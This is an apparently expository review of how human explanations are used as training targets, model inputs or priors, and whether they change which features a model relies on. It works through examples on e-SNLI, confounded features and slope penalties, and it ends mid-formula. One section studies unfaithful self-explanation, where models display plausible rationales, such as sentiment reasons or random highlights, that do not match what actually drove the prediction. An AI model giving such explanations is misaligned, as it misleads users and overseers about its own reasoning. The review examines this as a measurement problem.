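# Human explanations as training targets, model inputs or priors: which uses can change what a model relies on

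## What are human explanations, and what does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

In supervised machine learning, people give a model many inputs with the right label for each, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels. A human explanation is a person's answer to the question "why does this input have this label?" Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) use almost the same question in *Teach Me to Explain* and count 65 datasets of textual answers to it. Researchers first collected annotators' reasons in 2007, mainly to classify texts more accurately rather than to make the classifier easier to understand, according to *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023).

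Researchers have since used explanations as targets that a model learns to produce, inputs that it reads before it predicts, and priors that favour some parameter settings over others. Explanations appeal to researchers partly because they are said to push a model towards the relevant features of the data and away from accidental ones, a claim that *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) repeats. To test this claim, we need to be clear about what an explanation contains and what it means for a model to use a feature.

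### One item, two formats

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences relate. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The Stanford corpus SNLI holds about 570,000 such pairs, and Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, paid crowdworkers to explain the labels. One item looks like this:

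| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | A 2-3 year old **blond** child is kneeling on a couch. |
| Hypothesis | The child has **brown** hair. |
| Label | Contradiction |
| Highlight | "blond", "brown" |
| Free-text explanation | The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond. |

A highlight is the subset of the input that a person marks as the reason for the label. Hartmann and Sonntag represent it as a list of scores, one for each word, usually 1 for a marked word and 0 for the rest. A free-text explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences and may include facts that are not in the input. The two are closely tied in e-SNLI, because Camburu and colleagues required each worker to highlight words first and then write a sentence that reused at least half of them.

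A highlight shows which words the annotator meant without anyone having to interpret a sentence, but it doesn't show why those words matter. Marking "blond" and "brown" leaves out the reason they clash, which is that a child with blond hair does not have brown hair. In another e-SNLI pair, a dog runs on a track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. The written explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, and no selection of words from the two sentences states that fact. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that an annotator cannot highlight the reason a comment is labeled "no personal attack", because the reason is that something is missing. They make a similar complaint about neutral pairs in e-SNLI, where only the written explanation really justifies the label.

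Free text can express all of this, but only loosely. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park", and equally well why the same premise contradicts "there is no person in the park". The explanation alone doesn't determine the label, or how a model should treat each word. In practice, though, the label can usually be predicted from the explanation's wording. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to do this from the human explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. They also graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and nearly 20% for entailment pairs.

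### Reliance

A model relies on a feature to the degree that its prediction changes when someone changes that feature and holds the rest of the input fixed. In the item above, changing only "blond" to "brown-haired" removes the contradiction, so a model that uses the child's hair colour should move its probability away from "contradiction". If the output stays the same, the model did not rely on that word, even if its first answer was correct.

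Models often answer correctly without relying on the features people expect. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that received only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI labels right, while guessing would get about a third. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and the network could use them. It could not have relied on the word "blond" in the premise, since it never saw a premise.

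The size of the change in a model's predicted probabilities matters, as well as whether the top label flips. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that moving a probability from 49% to 51% can flip the top label, while a much larger move from 1% to 49% may not. They therefore measure total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the labels, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1. In one of their examples, the premise has four horses pulling a carriage and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the predictions of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, by 0.7.

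Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a related measure of reliance over a whole dataset. They replace a feature's value with the value from another, randomly drawn example, keep everything else the same, and divide the model's average loss after the swap by its average loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the swap doubles the loss. Unlike the shift in predictions, this measure requires the true labels, and it is undefined when the model's original loss is zero.

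Both measures are less clear-cut on text than the definition suggests. If a review contains "great" twice, deleting one occurrence may not change the prediction, even though the model uses the word. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether the feature is one occurrence or all of them. Broader features, such as sentiment, are harder to isolate because turning a positive review into a negative one requires rewriting several words, some of which may matter to the model for other reasons.

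### Why labels can leave the choice of feature open

Suppose that every training example is either a positive review of a film, with label 1, or a negative review of a restaurant, with label 0. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, use this case to introduce their experiments. Write s = +1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative, and t = +1 for a film and −1 for a restaurant. Let the model compute the probability of label 1 as

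p = σ(w₁s + w₂t),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are what training has to find.

In every training example s equals t, so the sum inside the brackets is (w₁ + w₂)s. The labels therefore constrain the sum of the weights but not how it is divided between them. Here are three models whose weights add up to 4, with the probability each gives to label 1 for a positive film review and two altered versions of it.

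| Model | w₁ (sentiment) | w₂ (topic) | Positive film review | Sentiment changed | Topic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three models classify every training example correctly and with identical confidence, but A relies only on sentiment, B only on topic, and C on both. The last column shows how they differ on a positive restaurant review, where A predicts 1, B predicts 0 and C favours neither label. A million more reviews of the original two kinds would not help us choose between the models, but one labelled positive restaurant review would. In principle, so would a person who pointed to the praise and said the label was about that.

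Sentiment and topic are confounded features here because they predict the label equally well throughout training, so labels alone cannot separate them. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Topic is spurious if the person wanted a sentiment classifier, but sentiment is spurious if they wanted to sort films from restaurants.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that is not otherwise in the picture. If they do, the most accurate model on such data has to use them, and telling it not to lowers its accuracy on that data. By contrast, when a spurious feature is perfectly confounded with the right one, a model that uses only the right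 feature fits the data just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors that model.

Fisher and colleagues call the set of models whose expected loss is within some small margin of a reference model's a Rashomon set. Such sets also occur outside toy examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on a large natural language inference dataset, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On held-out data of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not entail the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%. A model that predicts entailment whenever the two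 sentences contain the same words gets all of these pairs wrong.

Chance is not the only thing that determines which feature a model relies on, because models already favor some features when they start a task. Si and colleagues put 16 ambiguous examples into the prompts of two versions of GPT-3, then tested them on cases where the two features disagreed. Both versions generally relied on sentiment rather than on features such as length or the presence of one word. On sentence pairs, the original version tended to rely on shallow features such as word overlap, while the version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions relied on meaning.

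These models are old, but larger size does not seem to have solved the problem since. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu3 language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data, and finds that all three learned accidental correlations from it. One was a habit of giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model picked up such habits most consistently, but the larger ones clearly had them too.

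### What the model displays

A displayed explanation is whatever the model, or a separate explanation method, presents as the reason for a prediction. It may be a sentence the model generates or an attribution, which is a score for how much each part of the input contributed. Both kinds can misrepresent how the model made the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. A displayed explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model relies on. If model B were given a text generator trained on human explanations, it might well print "the reviewer enjoyed the film" for a positive film review. Readers would find this convincing, even though B would still be relying on topic. Gurrapu and colleagues write that a reader can understand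 a prediction simply by reading the rationale, but that is true only if someone has already established that the rationale is faithful.

Human approval cannot establish that an explanation matches a model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations cannot establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though every explanation would be false.

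The human explanations in a dataset have the same limitation. They give reasons why the label is right, but Siegel and colleagues note that a language model may reach that label through another valid reason or a spurious correlation. Checking faithfulness therefore requires changing the input and comparing the effect on the prediction with the explanation. Their test inserts words at random and measures the correlation between how much each word changes the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it. Checking only that influential words are mentioned would be too lenient, because an explanation that repeats the whole input would always pass. When Llama 2 70B gave its explanations after predicting, the correlation was 0.41 on e-SNLI and 0.08 on a set of commonsense questions. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and this test detected very little of it on the commonsense questions.

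In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two senses of "faithfulness", explanatory and causal, as Siegel and colleagues had two years earlier. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reports what drove the decision. In an example from the 2026 paper, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that he did it to be helpful. If adding that Jordan "secretly" stayed late changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the secrecy, because it changed the answer.

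Causal faithfulness adds the condition that the decision depends on the explanation, so that a different explanation could have led to a different answer. This requires the explanation to come before the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes the model's output as y ⊕ ε when the prediction y comes before the explanation ε, and as ε ⊕ y when the explanation comes first. In y ⊕ ε, the explanation comes too late to affect the answer, though it can still be accurate. In ε ⊕ y, the answer can depend on the explanation but doesn't have to, since a model can generate an explanation and then produce an answer that isn't based on it.

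Even when a model's prediction really depends on its explanation, that does not show which input features the model relies on. A version of model B could write its explanation first. Given a film review, it writes "the reviewer enjoyed it" and derives label 1 from that sentence. Changing the sentence changes the label. But changing the film to a restaurant, while keeping the praise, also changes the sentence and therefore the label. The prediction still depends on the topic, through a sentence about sentiment.

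Adding "because the reviewer liked it" to each training example may produce a model that relies on sentiment, or one that relies on topic but has learned to mention sentiment in its explanations. The central question is whether training with a person's explanation changes what the model relies on, the explanation it displays, or both.

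## How do targets, inputs and priors differ as uses of the same explanation?

A programmer can use the explanation "the child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond" as a target by training a model to write it, as an input by letting the model read it before answering, or as a prior by using it to push the model's weights towards the two hair colours. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) fits all of these uses into one equation, which makes it easier to see which part of the learning problem each one changes. A shorter workshop paper of the same title (Hase and Bansal, 2022) keeps the framework and updates the list of methods.

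### Where an explanation enters the equation

Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels and θ for the model's parameters. Training looks for the parameters that are most probable given the data, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate:

θ̂ = argmax p(θ|X,Y), where p(θ|X,Y) ∝ p(Y|X,θ) p(θ).

p(Y|X,θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the correct labels. The prior, p(θ), is how plausible those parameters were before anyone looked at the labels. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every θ and doesn't affect which θ is most probable.

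Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss that programmers minimise, −log p(Y|X,θ) − log p(θ). The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the second penalises parameters that are improbable under the prior. In the example of film and restaurant reviews, models A, B and C fit every label equally well, so only the penalty can rank them. A normal prior centred on zero, with the same variance for both weights, penalises the sum of their squares. That sum is 16 for A and B but 8 for C, so this prior selects C, which relies on both features.

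An explanation can therefore become part of Y, as something the model has to output, or part of X, as something it reads. It can also change p(θ). Hase and Bansal add a further possibility, a latent variable Z:

p(θ|X,Y) ∝ ∫ p(Y|Z,X,θ) p(Z|X) p(θ) dZ.

Z stands for information that helps with the prediction but does not come with the input, such as a document from a database or a description of the task. The integral averages over the possible values of Z, giving more weight to those more probable for this input. Hase and Bansal count both X and Z as model inputs.

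Using an explanation as a target or an input is easy in one respect, because a language model can write or read the sentence as it stands. A prior is a distribution over numbers, though, and a sentence about a child's hair doesn't mention any. Someone has to supply a rule that connects the two. Hase and Bansal call this rule an interpretation and write it as

p(θ|{e}) = I({e}),

where {e} is a set of explanations and I is the interpretation function. People can write this function by hand, or a model can learn it. If a reviewer's label came with the explanation "because of the praise", a programmer might put a narrow distribution around zero on the topic weight w₂ and a wide one on the sentiment weight w₁. Another programmer might read the same explanation as a claim about the word "great" and arrive at a different prior. Highlights need interpretation too, since "these two words are the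 reason" does not specify how small the influence of the other words should be.

Hase and Bansal use "prior" more loosely than is usual in statistics. Their prior is a distribution that may depend on the training data, and they call it a prior only because the final parameters depend on it. An explanation used as an input must also be interpreted, but in that case the network has to learn the interpretation from examples, and Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that it will match the human one.

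### Eight families of methods

Hase and Bansal draw a diagram for each family of methods to show which variables depend on which. Their two papers describe eight families, if we count the variants of a generated explanation as one.

| Family | Role | During training | At test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | Target | The model learns to output the label and the explanation | It predicts the label from the input alone |
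| Explanation per data point | Input | The model reads each example with its own explanation | A person must explain every new input |
| Global set | Input | The model reads every example with the same fixed set of explanations | It reads the new input with that set |
| Retrieval | Input | The model looks up explanations of other examples and reads them | It looks up explanations from the training data |
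| Generated intermediate variable | Input, with the human explanation as a target | One part learns to write explanations, and another learns to predict from them | The model writes an explanation, then predicts |
| In-context examples | Input | No training on the task | The model reads a few explained examples in its prompt |
| Regulariser or hypernetwork | Prior | The explanation adds a penalty, or a second network turns it into parameters | The resulting model reads the input |
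| Data augmentation | Prior | The explanation becomes a rule that labels more examples | The model reads the input alone |

In the multi-task family, the label and the explanation are separate outputs that usually share most of the model's parameters. Learning to write the explanation can alter those shared parameters, but the label need not depend on the explanation. Hase and Bansal reviewed four papers that used free-text explanations this way, and none found an improvement on the original task. They worried that a model could learn to produce coherent explanations without any effect on its task performance.

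Using human explanations as model inputs means that a person must explain every new example. This is reasonable in an interactive setting, where a person is already watching the system, and researchers have used it to correct reinforcement learning agents and programs that outline objects in images. Elsewhere, it comes close to giving the model the answer. The wording of an e-SNLI explanation usually reveals the label, so a model that reads these explanations at test time may score well simply because the annotator has already worked out the answer.

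The other input methods do not require new explanations. ExpBERT (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) represents a set of explanations as vectors and uses the same set for every prediction. Hase and Bansal say this works for up to a hundred or so explanations but cannot scale to many thousands.

They chose retrieval for their own experiments. Their model computes

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,e) p(e|x),

where the sum runs over the k explanations that a retriever ranks highest for the input x. This has the same structure as the equation with Z, except that a short sum replaces the integral. Suppose the retriever finds two explanations and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the classifier puts a probability of 0.9 on "contradiction" after reading the first and 0.4 after reading the second, the model's answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The weights come from comparing a vector for the input with a vector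 for each explanation, so training can improve the retriever along with the classifier.

During training, the model never retrieves the explanation written for the current example, because that explanation could give away the label and new inputs won't have explanations. Retrieval can therefore be useful only if the explanation for one example helps predict the label of another. One e-SNLI annotator explained a neutral label with "Not all babies are blonde", which might help with another pair about a baby's hair but is unlikely to help with a pair about a dog. Hase and Bansal built an artificial counting task largely to control how relevant one example's explanation is to other examples.

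A generated intermediate variable replaces the retrieved explanation with one that the model writes for the new input. Some systems write a single explanation, and others write one for each candidate label before choosing. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) describes a form of this for current language models. People or a language model first supply a rationale r, a series of reasoning steps, for each training example. Fine-tuning then maximises the probability that the model produces r followed by the answer y. By the chain rule of probability,

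p(r,y|x) = p(r|x) p(y|x,r).

The rationale is a target in the first factor and an input in the second. If the answer comes first, the factors become p(y|x) p(r|x,y), and the rationale is only a target. The same paper measures what the rationale adds by comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained on answers alone, using the same training settings.

Hase and Bansal added in-context examples in the 2022 paper. A user puts a few questions into the prompt with their answers and explanations, and the model answers a new question without any change to its parameters. The explanations can still affect which task the model infers it should do. Hase and Bansal write this unobserved task as τ and note that models evidently make some inference about it while processing the prompt.

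The last two families act through the prior. A regulariser might penalise a model for giving weight to words outside a highlight. A hypernetwork outputs the parameters of another network, so it can turn a written description of a class directly into a classifier for that class. Both are interpretation functions in a fairly literal sense, since they take explanations and return either a preference over parameters or the parameters.

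Hase and Bansal also treat data augmentation as a prior, though it looks less like one. In TACRED, a dataset for identifying how two people or things are related, the sentence "SUBJ's husband OBJ died in 1995", with placeholders for the names, has the label "spouse". The explanation is that the phrase "'s husband" occurs between the names and no more than five words separate them. A program can turn this into a rule, run it over unlabelled sentences, and add the matches to the training data with the same label. Because the rule will make mistakes, Hase and Bansal treat its labels as draws from a prior distribution over answers rather than as ordinary observations.

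They concluded in both papers that inputs were the most promising role. By 2022, they knew of free text improving performance on language tasks only through a global set of explanations, a retrieval model, or in-context learning with a 280-billion-parameter model. The one exception was a use as a prior that effectively reduced each explanation to an unordered bag of words. They did not rule out the other roles. This evidence is now several years old, and it concerns task performance. Models A and B score the same on reviews like those in their training data, so ranking uses of an explanation by accuracy does not show which one would make a model rely on sentiment instead of topic.

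### One piece of data in two roles

The boundaries between the roles are less firm than the table suggests. Hase and Bansal argue that the same piece of data can sometimes produce the same result as a target or as a prior, and they illustrate this with a regression on one variable. A student model predicts y as θx plus normally distributed noise of known variance, and it has a normal prior over the slope θ. The most probable slope is

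θ̂ = (Σxy + λm) / (Σx² + λ),

where m is the mean of the prior and λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

Suppose the data are (1, 1) and (2, 2), with m = 0 and λ = 1. A line through both points has slope 1, but the prior pulls the estimate towards zero, and the student arrives at 5/6, or about 0.83. A teacher who wants a slope of 0.5 has two ways to get it:

| What the teacher does | Calculation | Slope |
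|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5 + 0) / (5 + 1) | 0.83 |
| Adds the target (1, −1.5) | (3.5 + 0) / (6 + 1) | 0.50 |
| Moves the prior mean to −2 | (5 − 2) / (5 + 1) | 0.50 |

The teacher can obtain any slope s in the same way, by adding a second observation at x = 1 with the value 7s − 5 or by setting the prior mean to 6s − 5. In the second case, the interpretation function is the rule that turns the teacher's message into a prior mean. The teacher chose −1.5 for the added observation because of its effect on the slope. It is not a plausible measurement, since the student has already seen a value of 1 at the same x.

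The two methods give the same most probable slope but different uncertainty about it. If the noise variance is 1, the variance of the slope is 1/7 after the extra observation and 1/6 after the change of prior mean. The teacher could match both the slope and the variance that the extra observation gives by using a prior with a mean of −0.75 and a variance of 1/2. The student would arrive at this same prior by using Bayes' rule to update the original one on the extra point before seeing the other data. Any added observation can be incorporated into the prior this way, which is why it makes sense to count data augmentation as a prior.

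Training a model to write explanations is not equivalent to giving it a prior over features. The added target in the regression is another value of y, and the student produces every y with the same slope θ. A sentence of explanation is a different kind of output. If the student also has to output a number e for each x, using a second slope φ with its own independent prior, any values of e the teacher supplies affect the estimate of φ but leave θ at 5/6. The student can therefore learn to give perfect "explanations" without changing its predictions of y.

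Neural networks lie between these two cases, because they use many of the same parameters to predict labels and to write sentences. We can't tell from the regression whether the shared parameters will change in a way that affects reliance on a particular feature. Hase and Bansal offer the regression only as an illustration and say that neural language models would need a more serious analysis.

Their other example concerns inputs and priors. Let y depend on a continuous feature x₁ and a binary feature x₂:

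y = β₁₁x₁ + β₁₂x₂x₁.

Suppose β₁₁ = 2, β₁₂ = 3, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. If we treat x₂ as an ordinary input, the model computes 2 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 20. We can also treat x₂ as a description of the task, which is to multiply x₁ by 2 when x₂ is 0 and by 5 when x₂ is 1. The model then uses x₂ to choose the slope before computing 5 × 4 = 20. Here the interpretation function assigns probability 1 to the slope β₁₁ if x₂ = 0 and to β₁₁ + β₁₂ if x₂ = 1.

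The two models make the same prediction for every input, so no experiment on their predictions could distinguish them. In both, x₂ also controls how much the model relies on x₁, since raising x₁ by one unit changes the prediction by 2 or by 5, depending on x₂. An explanation given to a model as input could work like x₂, changing how the model uses the rest of the input without changing its weights.

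This example depends on x₂ being a clean switch whose meaning the modeller already knows. Hase and Bansal point out that the interpretation function is simple only in hindsight, and that a model would otherwise have to learn it. There is no known rule for turning a sentence such as "not all babies are blonde" into a weight for each word of the premise. A network given the sentence may learn such a rule, or it may use the sentence as just another input for predicting the label.

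### Sorting by mechanism instead

Hartmann and Sonntag organise much of the same literature by how explanations enter the model. For highlights, the dominant method is to regularise feature importance by adding an explanation loss to the usual classification loss. The explanation loss sums the distances between the human score for each word, aᵢ, and the score that an attribution method extracts from the model, âᵢ. For free text, the dominant method is to translate explanations into labelling rules with a semantic parser, a program that turns sentences into logical expressions. They also describe multi-task learning and "explain and predict" systems, which generate an explanation and then predict from it alone.

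These categories map easily onto the earlier framework. Regularisation and labelling rules are priors, multi-task learning uses explanations as targets, and explain-and-predict systems generate an intermediate variable. Retrieval and global sets have no heading of their own. Sorting by mechanism is more useful to someone who has collected highlights and wants to know how to use them. It is less useful for our question because it doesn't separate methods that put an explanation into the model's output from those that constrain its parameters.

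In their survey, Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that directly compared methods or explanation types, and they describe two exceptions. Pruthi and colleagues (2022) found that multi-task learning from highlights needed more training examples than regularisation and performed slightly worse. Stacey and colleagues (2022) applied regularisation to both highlights and free text and got similar results, but they used e-SNLI, where annotators had to reuse highlighted words in their sentences. The two formats may therefore have contained much the same information.

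Later surveys have not settled the matter. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) again describes a mechanism, a loss with three terms. The first rewards correct labels, the second rewards agreement between the model's explanations and human ones, and the third regularises the model's explanations without comparing them to human ones. One stated goal of such training is to generate meaningful explanations, which a method could do without changing what the model relies on.

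Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens still knew of no systematic comparison across a wider range of tasks when they wrote *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025). They trained four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, using highlights in two ways. They trained token classifiers to mark the highlighted words, and separately trained label classifiers with an extra loss that pushed the attention weights in the last layer towards the highlights. This second method, attention regularisation, improved the average score in 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. It helped most with BERT on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, where the score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

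Attention regularisation is a prior under Hase and Bansal's definitions, because the classifier reads ordinary text and the highlights affect only the loss. Kamp and colleagues, however, describe it as a way of incorporating highlights "in the input". We can't use their experiments to rank targets against priors, because they scored the token classifiers on finding highlighted words and the regularised classifiers on predicting labels.

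Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, using models that identify the site of a cancer from pathology reports. In preliminary tests, highlights worked worse as word-level labels or attention masks than as short extra training examples carrying the report's label. The researchers then added 96,679 of these short examples to 87,252 full reports. The accuracy of their basic model rose from 88.5% to 88.8%, which was not a significant improvement. Adding the same number of full reports instead raised it to 90.3%. The highlights averaged about 14 words and the reports about 590, so a specialist who labels another report gives the model far more text to learn from. The comparison helps in deciding how to use annotators' time, but we can't tell from accuracy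 alone which words the models used.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measure what a model relies on, though with images rather than text. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that often appeared with the correct label, such as a coloured square in the corner. The human explanation was a mask showing where the clothing was. One group of methods used the mask to make new training images, for example by removing everything except the clothing. Another group used the same mask to penalise attributions outside the clothing.

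Methods that alter images and methods that constrain attributions are both priors in Hase and Bansal's framework, but their effects differed. When Dembinsky and colleagues broke the link between shortcut and label at test time, the methods that altered images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average and increased reliance on the clothing. The methods that constrained attributions improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but they were better at making the attributions match the human mask, raising the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points. Results also varied among the methods that altered images. Training on the clothing alone worked best when it removed the shortcut. It helped less when the shortcut was a tint over the whole picture, because cutting out the background left the tint on the clothes. Training the model to make uncertain predictions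 when the clothing was missing rarely helped.

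## Which uses could in principle change what a model relies on?

A model with two features is enough to compare the three uses. Let x₁ and x₂ each take the value 1 or −1, and suppose that they are equal in every labelled training example, with a label y that equals both. A person says that x₁ is the reason for the label. The model is

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

As with sentiment and topic in the film reviews, the labels fix only the sum of the weights, which here has to be 1. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017) work through the same case in *Learning Credible Models*.

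At an input where the two features differ, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model predicts w₁ − w₂. An explanation can therefore change what the model relies on only if it affects w₁ − w₂. Derivations below without a named source are the author's own.

### Priors

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, again favours equal weights, here (0.5, 0.5). Statisticians call this method ridge regression, and Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that it always gives identical features identical weights. Gradient descent without a penalty reaches the same weights if both start at zero, because the two features are equal and so both weights receive the same update at every step.

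Other general-purpose penalties don't single out x₁ either. The lasso penalises |w₁| + |w₂|, which is 1 for the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and everything in between, so it leaves infinitely many solutions, as Park and Stefanski (2025) observe in *Fractional Ridge Regression*. They propose a penalty that reduces to |w₁w₂| here. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so it favours a model with one feature but doesn't determine which one. These penalties and the labels are all symmetric in the two features, so only the person's remark distinguishes x₁ from x₂.

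The simplest interpretation function turns that remark into a penalty λw₂². The classification loss and the penalty are both zero only at (1, 0), so their sum is lowest there for any positive λ.

| Added to the labels | Weights | Prediction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any pair with sum 1 | Any number |
| Weak weight decay | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Penalty on w₂² | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Penalty on w₁² | (0, 1) | −1 |

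If training also includes weight decay of strength μ, the two penalties compete. When both penalties are weak compared with the label loss, w₂ = μ/(2μ + λ). Equal strengths give weights of about (0.67, 0.33), and the explanation penalty has to be eight times as strong as the weight decay to reach (0.9, 0.1).

The last row of the table shows the result if the person had named x₂. That model fits the training data just as well, so a mistaken explanation would change the model as easily as a correct one, and the training loss would not reveal the mistake. When features are only partly confounded, some labels can conflict with a mistaken explanation. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) describe an explanation as a constraint that shrinks the set of allowed models. Choosing a model from a smaller set takes fewer labels, but if the constraint is wrong or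 too strict, the set may no longer contain an accurate model.

The exact form of the penalty matters as well. Wang and colleagues discuss what they call a naive approach, which penalises the square of the named feature's weight and the absolute value of the other one. One version minimises w₁²/2 + |w₂|. If the label is x₁, this gives the weights (1, 0), as intended. But suppose we multiply the labels by 4, so that the weights must add up to 4. The minimum is then at (1, 3), and the model relies mostly on the feature that the person did not name. Squares grow faster than absolute values, so a large weight on x₁ becomes more expensive than the same weight on x₂. Wang and colleagues replace this with a penalty that scales in proportion to the weights,

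|w₂| + √(w₁² + w₂²),

which selects (4, 0) here and (1, 0) in the original problem.

### When the slope is misleading

A neural network has no single weight w₂ to penalise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the slope of the output with respect to each irrelevant feature instead. In a simplified form, with one output f and one irrelevant feature, their method adds

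λ Σ (∂f/∂x₂)²

to the loss, where the sum runs over the training examples. In the linear model the slope is w₂ everywhere, so this is just the earlier penalty. In a curved model the slope at one point can be very different from the slope elsewhere.

The model f = tanh(10x₂) ignores x₁ completely. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. At x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model outputs 1 and −1 to eight decimal places, so it fits every label. Its slope at those points is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. The penalty squares this slope, so it is almost zero, even though changing x₂ from 1 to −1 reverses the prediction.

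Replacing the 10 with a smaller number makes the curve gentler and the penalty more effective:

| Model | Output at x₂ = 1 | Slope at x₂ = 1 | Squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x₂) | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| tanh(2x₂) | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| tanh(5x₂) | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| tanh(10x₂) | 1.0000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

All four models rely only on x₂. Training that rewards both a good fit and a small slope can therefore move a model down this table instead of making it rely on x₁.

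We might hope that weight decay would rule out such steep functions, but a step doesn't need large weights. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input. The function

f = ReLU(2x₂ + 1) − ReLU(2x₂ − 1) − 1

equals 1 at x₂ = 1 and −1 at x₂ = −1, and its slope is exactly zero at both. No value of λ would make the penalty notice it.

Ross and colleagues noted that slopes can be small far from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and gave this as a reason to shrink the slopes of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones. Unlike the simplified penalty, theirs uses the slope of the summed logarithms of the class probabilities, which don't flatten out when the probabilities do. If a classifier computes the probability σ(20x₂), which is tanh(10x₂) rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the slope in their penalty is about 20 in size at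 the training points, so the penalty detects the problem.

Taking logarithms can undo the flattening caused by the final sigmoid, but not flattening inside the network. For example, a model whose probability is σ(4 tanh(10x₂)) gives the correct class a probability of 0.98. Its prediction depends entirely on x₂, yet the slope of the summed logarithms is only about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because the tanh flattens the output before it reaches the sigmoid.

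Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a more general version of this point for Gaussian processes, a method that starts from a prior over smooth functions. Even if the slope in the irrelevant direction is zero at every training point, the function can still change when the irrelevant feature does. The change has a lower bound, which becomes small only when the prior strongly favours smooth functions. They also trained a small network on two-dimensional data. With a slope penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary ran in the right direction past every training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it, but programmers can usually smooth a network only as a whole, which also limits how sharply it can respond to the features it should use.

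A guarantee from Pukdee and colleagues shows how far the training points can take us. Suppose a model satisfies an explanation constraint on k randomly drawn inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average violation on new inputs from the same source is at most

2R + √(ln(4/δ)/2k),

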